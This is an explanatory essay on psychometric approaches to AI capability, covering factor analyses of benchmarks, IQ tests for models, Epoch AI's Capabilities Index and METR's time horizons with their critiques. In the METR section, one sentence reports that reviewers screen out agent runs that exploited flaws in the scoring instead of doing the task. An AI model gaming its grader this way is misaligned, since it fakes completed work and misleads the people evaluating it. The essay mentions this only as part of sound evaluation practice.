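In 2006 the psychologists Visser, Ashton and Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. Most of the tests of thinking correlated with one another and with g, while the tests of musical and bodily ability correlated much less with g. Gardner replied that the tests relied too much on language and logic. His point about brain injuries is weaker than it looks, because g describes differences between people, and two abilities can depend on different parts of the brain and still tend to be high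 in the same people.

Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist, attacked the idea of g in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused psychologists of treating a mathematical summary as a thing in the head. He also stressed that the same kind of data can be summarized in other ways. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone had described it with several group factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, and no general factor. The two descriptions can fit the correlations equally well, so the mathematics does not show which is real.

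Psychometricians answer that Thurstone's factors correlate with each other, and that factor-analyzing them yields g again. They add that g depends little on the choice of tests, since the general factors from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95. It also predicts school results, job performance and health. These replies show that g is more than an artifact of the method, but they do not refute Gould's first charge, because Thomson's small abilities would also produce a stable general factor that predicts success at work.

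Most researchers now accept that mental abilities form a hierarchy. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and in 1993 described three levels, with g at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow skills at the bottom. Raymond Cattell had already distinguished two of the broad abilities, *fluid* reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and *crystallised* knowledge, which they acquire. Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory combines these accounts and includes both Spearman's general factor and Thurstone's separate abilities. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed an AGI score based on it.

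### Factor studies of AI models

To apply these methods to AI, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but they preferred three factors to a single general one, and labelled them comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Together they explained 82% of the variance. The statistical fit was poor, as expected with so few models.

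Ilić and Gignac (2024) removed near-duplicates from a set of 3,862 models, leaving 591. They could not get an acceptable fit when they sorted the benchmarks into the broad abilities of Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, but a general factor plus one narrower factor fit better. Ruan and colleagues (2024), who wanted to predict how future models would perform, found that the first component across 77 models explained about 80% of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an Oxford thesis that also analyses 4,395 models, reports both results.

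Two further studies appeared in 2026. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though only 19 had results on all five of his core benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did a similar analysis in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, using benchmarks created since 2023.

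| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | 33%, 31% and 17% (three factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% (general factor) |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 benchmarks | about 80% (first component) |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks since 2023 | about 50% (first component) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% (first component) |
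| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 tasks | 72% of the shared variance (largest factor) |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, since the studies used different methods and numbers of tests. With five benchmarks, for example, Krakauer's first component would explain 20% of the variance even if the scores were unrelated. The three factors in Burnell and colleagues' study conflict less with the other results than they seem to, because they correlate with each other at 0.43, 0.51 and 0.22. The first component of those correlations explains about 60% of the factors' variance. Psychometricians answered Thurstone in the same way, though with 29 models the correlations here are very uncertain.

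A group of AI models can have a strong general factor even if none of them is generally capable. Krakauer suggests that a claim to be approaching AGI should be a claim about the correlations between benchmarks. But models that were all bad at everything could have a very strong general factor, as long as the slightly better ones were slightly better on every test. The factor describes how the models in a group differ, and it does not reflect any weakness they all share, because the analysis first subtracts the average score on each test. If every model lost 30 points on tasks with images, none of the correlations would change. AI models can therefore have a dominant general factor and still be very uneven compared with people.

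### Is there anything besides the general factor?

Epoch AI found a second component of borderline statistical significance. High scores on it were associated with better performance at computer use and office tasks, and low scores with better performance at vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as typical of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest-scoring all came from OpenAI.

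Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them at once. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

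People who expect superintelligence in virtually all domains have a stronger case in the deep world, where progress on the things companies can train for would carry over to everything else. In the contingent world, each area needs its own data and training. AI could still overtake people in one area after another, and Epoch AI expects broad improvement as long as the investment continues. But success in mathematics would be little evidence of ability in areas that nobody had paid to improve.

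Krakauer looked for further structure by removing the first component and correlating what was left. Most of these correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and he concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. The average is poor evidence for this, because the method makes it negative. Removing a component with equal weights amounts to subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remainders must then add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on others. For five tests with equal weights and equally large remainders, this alone produces an average correlation of −0.25.

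Among the pairs that stayed positive, competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming exercises (0.53). These correlations could reflect broad abilities below the general factor, as in Carroll's hierarchy, or they could be due to chance. When Krakauer shuffled the scores 10,000 times to see what chance would produce, only the first component was clearly larger than in the shuffled data.

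### The effect of release date and size

Developers build each new model to improve on the last, which creates correlations between benchmark scores that have no counterpart among human test-takers. Suppose that average scores on four benchmarks all rise by 10 points a year, and that each model's scores vary around this trend randomly and independently, typically by 10 points. Among models released in the same month, the benchmarks would not correlate. Among models spread evenly over six years, they would correlate at 0.75, and the first component would explain 81% of the variance. Several of the percentages in the table are no higher than 81%.

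In Epoch AI's database, the typical correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73, and it is nearly as high for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for those from the same one (0.79). But Epoch AI gives the same warning about these figures, because some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart in time will come out in the same order on almost any test.

Krakauer checked how much of his general factor was due to time. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. It was also 77% among seven models released between April and September 2024, a period too short for release date to matter much. So models that are unusually good for their date on one benchmark tend to be unusually good on the others too. He also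 reports that the factor was stronger in the preceding year, at 92%, and attributes the fall to developers specialising. Since each period includes only seven models, the fall could easily be due to chance.

Models differ in size as well as release date. Companies often release a large and a small version on the same day, and the large one is usually better at everything. Kearns argues that the general factor in earlier studies is mostly a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. In his conventional factor analysis, the largest factor explained 72% of the shared variance, and parameter count accounted for nearly half of the differences between models on that factor. In his preferred analysis, which takes size into account, two factors of similar importance (41% and 36%) replaced the dominant one.

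Kearns's own results suggest that the change came from another assumption in his preferred analysis, that scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. When he used the curve but left size out, the two largest factors came out at 41% and 37%, almost exactly what they were with size included, so the curve seems to have split the dominant factor. In a separate check, he subtracted the effect of size from every score, and the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size explains part of the general factor in his data, but much of it remains.

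Whether researchers should remove the effect of model size is also debatable. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary only because older children have bigger feet and know more words, so the correlation rightly disappears when researchers control for age. In AI models, size may be more like a cause of general ability than a distraction from it. If larger models do become better at everything, size is one of the reasons a general factor exists. It would still be risky to assume that the next increase in size will help with tasks that no benchmark covers.

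### Ability scales that do not depend on other models

Factor analysis finds only abilities that vary within the group being tested. If all the models in a study write grammatical English, grammar will not show up as a factor, no matter how much their usefulness depends on it. The ADeLe Team, which developed a set of AI tests called ADeLe, argues that factor analysis needs a stable population and diverse tests. Human populations change slowly, and psychologists spent decades broadening their tests, but AI models and benchmarks change every few months. This may be why one study finds three factors and another finds one.

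In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) instead chose in advance which abilities to measure. They described 18 kinds of demand a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or understanding other people's minds. Each has levels from 0 to 5 and above. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

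A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success, judged on questions where no other demand is higher. In Zhou and colleagues' 2025 preprint, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of each of the hardest questions would have lowered that percentage to below 40% but left the ability score at 4.3. Adding new models to the study would not have changed the ability score either.

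The scales help explain results that otherwise look contradictory. One small DeepSeek model got 90.5% on one benchmark of mathematical reasoning and 13.3% on another. The second requires more reasoning than the model is capable of, so the question of whether it "can reason" has no useful yes-or-no answer. The scales also predict success on unfamiliar kinds of task. Given one question that GPT-4o would answer correctly and one that it would get wrong, a predictor based on the 18 ratings identified which was which about 85% of the time.

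This approach does not rule out a general factor. The 18 abilities could still rise together, and Zhou and colleagues tested only 15 models, none newer than early 2025. But they did find that different changes to a model affect different abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while reasoning and the understanding of other minds improved most in models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. If the abilities had exactly the same cause, one would expect smaller differences. The researchers also chose the list of abilities themselves, and a different list might give different results.

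### IQ tests for AI

When a model's IQ test is scored using the table for people, the score has its usual meaning only if the test has *measurement invariance*, which requires that test-takers with the same underlying ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists check this before they compare people from different countries, for example. A vocabulary question about cricket would fail the check if Americans got it wrong more often than equally able Britons.

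Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing pattern in a three-by-three grid. People get about 81% right when the patterns are pictures, but nine volunteers got only about 44% right when the researchers turned the patterns into strings of letters and symbols. The models did better with text than with pictures. Whether a model appears more or less intelligent than people can therefore depend on the format of the questions, even though both versions supposedly measure the same kind of reasoning.

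In another test, the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes and tries not to reopen boxes unnecessarily. The 11 human volunteers lost points mainly because they forgot which boxes they had opened, and they did almost perfectly once they could see a record of their moves. The models always had such a record, yet several scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers also described the boxes in words. The test seems to measure memory in people but, in these models, largely the ability to read a picture and use what it shows. The human samples were tiny, and newer models may read pictures much better. But even a perfect score would not mean that a model had the kind of memory the test measures in people.

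An IQ of 130 puts a person in roughly the top 2% of the population. Employers and schools care about this because people with high scores also tend to do well at many other things. A model that gets as many answers right has matched those people on the test, but the link between scores and other performance comes from studies of people and would have to be established separately for models. The score is even less informative if the model was trained on the questions or close copies of them. Some parts of an IQ test may not be worth giving to a model. Zhou and colleagues' preprint mentions working memory and processing speed as human abilities that reveal little about AI. Software can easily store a list of digits, whereas repeating a long list backwards is hard enough for a person to be a useful sign of other abilities.

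## Two capability scales: the Epoch index and the time horizon

Most arguments about how fast AI is improving now refer to one of two scales that researchers designed for machines rather than people. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. The *time horizon*, from the research nonprofit METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. An ECI score is a number such as 174 and a time horizon is a duration such as 12 hours, but the two are calculated with nearly the same mathematics.

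### One curve for ability and difficulty

Both scales use *item response theory*, a family of models that estimate test-takers' ability and tasks' difficulty together from patterns of success. A raw percentage mixes the two up, since 80% on an easy exam may take less ability than 40% on a hard one. Item response theory separates them by placing test-takers and tasks on the same line. In a common version,

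chance of success = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 when *x* is 0. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty of a task therefore has an even chance of success. The slope sets how quickly the chance rises as ability increases.

The European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL uses this curve to check an English exam for air traffic controllers. It uses the Rasch model, a version in which every question has the same slope. On one form of the exam, the median question has a difficulty of 0.128 and the easiest has a difficulty of −3.491. With a slope of 1, a candidate with an ability of 0.128 would get the median question right half the time and the easiest about 97% of the time.

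According to the manual for the statistics program Stata, if the statistical model fits the data exactly, a person's estimated ability doesn't depend on which questions they answered, apart from sampling error, and a question's difficulty doesn't depend on who answered it. This makes it possible to compare AI models that never took the same test. In practice no statistical model fits exactly, and the comparisons become less reliable as the fit gets worse.

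Each approach needs a way to estimate how difficult the tasks are. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the demands of each question. Epoch AI infers difficulty from models' scores, and METR uses the time people need to complete the tasks.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the index. They predict the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

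score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_*b* × (C_*m* − D_*b*))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The formula applies to a whole benchmark, not a single question. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can answer one can answer most of the others.

Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 160. The formula gives a model at 146 a score of σ(0.1 × −14) = σ(−1.4), or about 20%. It gives 50% for a model at 160 and about 80% for a model at 174.

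The same benchmark would barely distinguish between much stronger models. Going from 160 to 170 raises the score from 50% to 73%, but going from 200 to 210 raises it only from 98.2% to 99.3%, a difference that a few badly written questions could hide. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off in benchmark design. A benchmark whose questions are about equally hard is precise over a narrow range of ability, while one whose questions vary widely in difficulty covers a wide range but has few questions at each level, so its results are noisy.

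No single benchmark covers the whole range from the models of 2023 to those of 2026, so Epoch AI links benchmarks through models tested on more than one. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1. A model that scores 80% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one has a capability 14 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 14 points below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 28 points more difficult. If an old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark and a new model scores 50% on the hard one, the new model is 28 points more capable, even though the two models share no test.

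Real scores can look much like this. In the data accompanying Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a version of GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock competition in school mathematics and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. These two scores help to place the benchmarks relative to each other.

A computer fits all the scores at once. It starts with every capability and difficulty at zero, then adjusts them, along with the slopes, until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with three or fewer benchmark results, which provide too few links. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that models count as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable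 models do badly on them. This is no more circular than working out chess ratings from the results of games.

The fit does not determine the scale's zero or unit, so someone has to choose them. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because the differences between them stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Anders Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water. The index is therefore meant as an interval scale, and a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

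Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number per model is a simplification, but it works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation in results on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that involves images, where Google's Gemini models did better. This pattern resembles the second component that Epoch AI found in its factor analysis and associated with Claude. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives every test-taker four abilities, partly because a single order of difficulty can't accommodate benchmarks that are trivial for people and hard for AI.

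The index also shares the faults of its benchmarks. Developers can train for specific benchmarks, which raises a model's score more than its usefulness. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more than other developers. A model built for one field may score low even if it is excellent in that field. Scores can also change slightly when Epoch AI adds new benchmarks, because it fits all the data together.

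When every model scores near zero on a new benchmark, the scores don't show whether the benchmark is hard or nearly impossible. Ho and colleagues suspected that their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

### What a score of 174 means

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. Six days later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

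At that pace, the best models would go from 20% to 80% on the imaginary benchmark above in two years. That fits Epoch AI's observation that real benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A gain of five points in about two months is more than twice the earlier pace. But the best score rises in jumps, when a company releases a stronger model, so a single jump is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

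A point on the index has no fixed meaning in the real world. If a model at 160 gains 14 points, its score rises from 50% to 98.5% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.3, but only to 67% on one with the same difficulty and a slope of 0.05. How much the same gain matters to an accountant or a biologist depends on how difficult their work is on this scale, which the index doesn't measure. Epoch AI says that the index's values are meaningful only when compared with each other.

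Whether progress on the index is linear or exponential depends partly on how it is described. Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be as impressive at 140 as at 100. This is justified because, on the curve for any given benchmark, a 10-point gain always multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor. If the curve's slope is 0.1, that factor is e, or about 2.7.

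But one could just as well give each model a "strength" *S* equal to e^(0.1 × ECI), and each benchmark a strength calculated from its difficulty in the same way. For a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the formula then becomes

score = *S*(model) / (*S*(model) + *S*(benchmark))

Every predicted score is exactly the same as before, but a gain of 14 points a year now means that strength is multiplied by e^1.4, or about 4, every year. The straight line has become an exponential curve, and no benchmark result could show which description is right. A chart of the index can therefore show whether the pace has changed relative to the past, if one accepts the index's spacing, but not whether intelligence is growing exponentially.

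To give the index a more concrete meaning, Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizons. When Epoch AI launched the index, each gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, so linear growth in the index meant exponential growth in the time horizon.

### From task length to time horizon

METR's scale is easier to grasp because it uses hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and clear criteria that a program can use to score the result. The shortest tasks take people seconds. From January 2026 until an update that November, METR used a set of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1, none longer than 30 hours.

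METR then hires professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. About four people typically attempt each task (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. This suits completion times because they tend to differ by factors rather than by fixed amounts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it relied on an expert's estimate.

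Next, an AI agent attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical puzzles, writes it in a form equivalent to

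chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and β is the slope per doubling of that time. *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon, since the chance of success is 1/2 when *t* equals *h*. The curve is the one Epoch AI uses, with log₂ *h* as ability and log₂ *t* as difficulty.

Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. For an 80% chance of success, the expression inside σ must equal ln 4, which is about 1.39. The task must therefore be 1.39/0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter than 8 hours, or about 1.6 hours long.

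| Time a person needs | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 1.6 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 20% |

The difference matters when somebody quotes a horizon, because an AI that "can do a day's work" by the 50% measure fails one time in five on tasks of an hour and a half. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

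The 80% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. Suppose a new model does slightly better on very long tasks, which moves the 50% horizon in the example to 9 hours but flattens the slope to 0.5. Its 80% horizon then falls from 1.6 hours to 1.3, even if the model does no worse on short tasks. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) acknowledges this effect and says the 80% horizon began as something of an afterthought.

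A time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an AI can work unsupervised. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Doing many short tasks in a row also doesn't count as one long task. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

An AI's chance of success also varies widely between tasks near its horizon, rather than being about 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. If an AI's attempts at a task were independent, and its chance of success depended only on how long the task takes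 people, all attempts would have the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure is 83%. Something besides length makes a task easy or hard for a given AI, and the horizon averages over it.

### The trend since 2025

METR published the first results in March 2025 and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-4, from 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes on METR's scale. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. The first three figures in the table below come from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The fourth comes from Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) and describes the trend in the Time Horizon 1.1 data.

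| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | about 4 months | 8-fold |
| METR's update of November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The last row comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Their update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). A doubling every 3.6 months would turn a horizon of 8 hours into 80 hours within a year. The models did less well on tasks that require judgment.

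The rows are not strictly comparable, because METR changed its tasks twice over this period, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) warns that the trend depends partly on the mix of tasks. Still, growth is very fast even by the slowest estimate in the table. If the trend were really flat, METR's earlier figures would have to be wrong by a large factor, and increasingly wrong for newer models.

At 5 points per doubling, the Epoch index's rise of 14 points a year amounts to a doubling of the time horizon about every 4.3 months. This agrees with the trend, but partly because the conversion rate comes from matching the index to METR's own horizons. A better check is how closely the two scales agree about individual models. Ho and colleagues found that the index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while the typical single benchmark accounted for 62%. The agreement is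 strong, but release dates account for part of it, as they do for the correlations between benchmarks.

### Does human time measure difficulty for AI?

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's formula makes the stricter assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. In October 2026, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, they replaced the straight line with a *spline*, a flexible curve that could bend anywhere provided difficulty never fell as human time rose. All the AIs shared the same curve. In their fuller version, each task also had its own difficulty, and tasks from the same family could resemble one another.

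A flexible curve will always fit existing data better than a straight line, so they tested it on data that had not been used to fit it. They divided the 79 families of tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four of them, used it to predict the results on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The flexible curves were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. For most individual AIs, however, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

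The fitted curve is nearly straight, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost level. For an AI, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder than one that takes 3 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Where the curve is level, steady progress can look like a sudden jump. Suppose an AI's ability grows at a steady rate that doubles its horizon every four months where the curve is straight. If the four doublings from 2 to 32 minutes together add only as much difficulty as one ordinary doubling, the horizon will grow sixteenfold in four months, even though ability is growing no faster than before. Where the curve is steep, the horizon would seem to stall.

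This correction matters a lot for models from the time of GPT-4, whose horizons METR put between 2 and 15 minutes. It matters much less for the recent trend, because the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They point out that METR's model does not use release dates, so the growth cannot be an assumption of the model.

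Their method estimates each AI's ability directly, before converting it into hours. When they rescaled these estimates, the results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected horizons did. One can therefore read METR's chart as a chart of ability, much like the Epoch index, with an axis labelled in hours. The ability estimates seem sound, but the labels are inaccurate between 2 and 30 minutes. The old data included no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it can't be used to check the labels beyond that point.

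The time a task takes humans may also be a poor guide to whether AI can do it outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which human time did little to predict whether AI would succeed at understanding videos, and a later study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon could still be calculated in such fields, but a longer one would be little help in predicting which tasks the AI could do.

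### How accurate the horizons are

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, even when it comes from two or three people or from an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by about as much as one person differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

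The doubling time is stable because it depends only on ratios. If successive models have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and everyone's times should really be 2.3 times as long, the true horizons are 2.3, 4.6, 9.2 and 18.4 hours, and each is still twice the one before. An error distorts the trend only if the correction factor changes with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving harder tasks to stronger people, which its public data cannot rule out. Because stronger people work faster, the long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and real progress would be faster than the chart suggests.

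Several other biases affect the horizons, in different directions. METR counts only people's successful attempts, and those who would have needed longest may give up or fail, so the recorded times tend to be too short. But METR's testers come to each task with no background, and someone who already knew the project would often be quicker. METR therefore thinks its times are probably too long for experts in their usual jobs, and suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

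METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the small number of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. It also reports that correcting a mistake in METR's curve fitting lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

Saturation made these problems worse in 2026. To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. When a model completes nearly everything, a few failures on the longest tasks determine the estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The long tasks also had the weakest human data. Only 5 of the 31 in Time Horizon 1.1 had measured human times.

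In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks in the November update address this problem, but they are expensive to test on people. A month-long task would need several professionals for a month each, and if only half of them succeeded, the cost per successful completion would double.

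### Objections and replies

Critics often complain that METR's tasks are too tidy. METR has rated its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", features that it expected to be more common in real work and to affect how well AI does. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average score is 3.2 out of 16 and no task scores above 8. In its first study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically. METR also says that an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

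The trend may be real for tidy tasks, but their tidiness limits what we can conclude from it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times as long as those that OpenAI and Google observed on their own internal work. These extrapolations apply the conversion between the two scales well beyond the models it was based on, so the gap may come partly from the conversion and partly from the messiness of the work.

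Others worry that companies could game the chart. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) observed that only 14 tasks were in the 1-to-4-hour range and that METR had published descriptions of the larger collection that most of its tasks came from. Many tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests, so a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests. One commenter argued that there were too few data for reliable conclusions, citing METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

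METR has since enlarged the task set for Time Horizon 1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. When it retested 14 models, their new horizons generally fell within the old confidence intervals. This suggests that the original results did not depend much on which tasks happened to be chosen. It is weaker evidence against gaming, because a company that trained heavily on cybersecurity contests would probably do well on new contests too. The wide intervals for single models matter less for the trend, which rests on many models over several years.

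Another criticism concerns the curves fitted to the data. A commenter who defended METR on the first point noted that many different curves relating success to task length produce the same exponential trend. The trend's future course is harder to settle. Moss fitted four reasonable models of how horizons change over time and found that they described the past almost equally well but disagreed strongly about the future. METR prefers the exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and because nothing in the data suggested a slowdown. The two views are compatible, since the exponential is the simplest description of what has happened but the data do not yet exclude a curve that speeds up or levels off.

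METR also cites its own follow-up work, which found similar exponential growth in other fields, with longer or shorter horizons. A critic replied at Transformer, an AI news site, that this is not independent confirmation, because many of the human times are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, the tasks are just as unrealistic, and the companies train hard for all of these benchmarks. The critic is right that these shared faults weaken the support. But guessed times and unrealistic tasks would not obviously produce steady growth by themselves. Training for the benchmarks could, but training that improves performance in one field after another is a kind of progress, though a narrower kind than the charts suggest.

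Some people think METR's method understates progress. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* objects to requiring the same reliability from AI at every task length. People fail at long tasks more often than at short ones, so an AI that completes 40% of month-long tasks might already be better than the professionals it is compared with, yet its 50% horizon would be less than a month. The post proposes measuring AI against human success rates instead. The figure in its title is more than 800,000 years, which shows how unreliable such a measure can be when there is little human data. Its author agrees that METR needs better human baselines and does not treat the current ones as good enough to say when AI will match people at software.

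## Using human ability as the yardstick

To compare AI with people, METR timed paid professionals, ARC Prize tested members of the public, and Haznitrama and colleagues gave Raven's matrices to nine volunteers. An AI that beats one of these groups could lose to another. "Human-level" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies which people, which tasks, and what tools and time both sides may use.

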